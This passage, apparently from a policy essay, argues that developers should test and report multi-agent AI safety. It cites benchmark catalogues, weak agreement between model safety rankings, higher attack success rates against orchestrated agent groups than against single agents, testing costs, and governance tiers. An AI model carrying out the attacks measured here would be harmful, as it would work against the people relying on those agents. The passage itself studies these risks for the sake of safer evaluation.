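*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this position. It catalogues 40 sets of safety tests, nine of which focus on multi-agent risks. All nine confine the agents to sandboxes with a limited choice of tools. None tests whether one agent's error would set off a chain of failures in a real product, or what agents would do after working together for a long time.

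Li and colleagues also ran twelve models through four sets of tests and found practically no agreement about which models were safest, with a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). But those tests covered harmful requests, prompt injection and misaligned goals, and none was a multi-agent test. Developers publish results and set thresholds for single models despite such disagreements, so a lack of consensus is a weak reason to publish nothing about groups of agents.

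The existing tests can also find large effects. In one of the nine, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group under an orchestrator. A developer could report a comparison like this for a new model without claiming to have measured every multi-agent risk.

Cost is a more serious obstacle, at least for outsiders. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios one after another, once in every arrangement, takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens. They say most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments. Frontier developers can afford far more computing, so if they don't run these tests, few others may be able to.

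### Failures beyond one company's reach

Some problems may be beyond a developer's control. Google DeepMind's researchers gave this as one reason for leaving structural risks out of their 2025 safety plan. Casper and Mindermann likewise write that "no single actor" can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

The Gradient Institute gives the argument its most careful form by dividing multi-agent settings into three tiers.

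| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | An insurer's agents process claims together |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on common rules | Shops' and suppliers' agents trade in one marketplace |
| Open environments | Nobody has central authority | Strangers' agents meet on the public internet |

An organisation can change or stop every agent in the first tier, but only its own agents in a marketplace. On the open internet, it may not even know whose agents it is dealing with. The controls then depend increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure, such as a reliable way to identify agents.

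The group orders in *Worse Together* are an example of a problem that a marketplace or delivery service might solve better than a model's developer. Paliskara and colleagues added a check that stopped an agent from placing an order until it had read all its messages. When they reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams, 73% honoured the request with the check and 46% without it. An ordering service could add such a check for every agent that uses the service, whoever built the model.

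But the argument applies much less to singular governance, the tier that includes the sepsis team. OpenAI's Ultra mode and Meta's Muse Spark Contemplating also use teams that one company designs with its own model, so each company can test how the agents in its teams behave toward one another.
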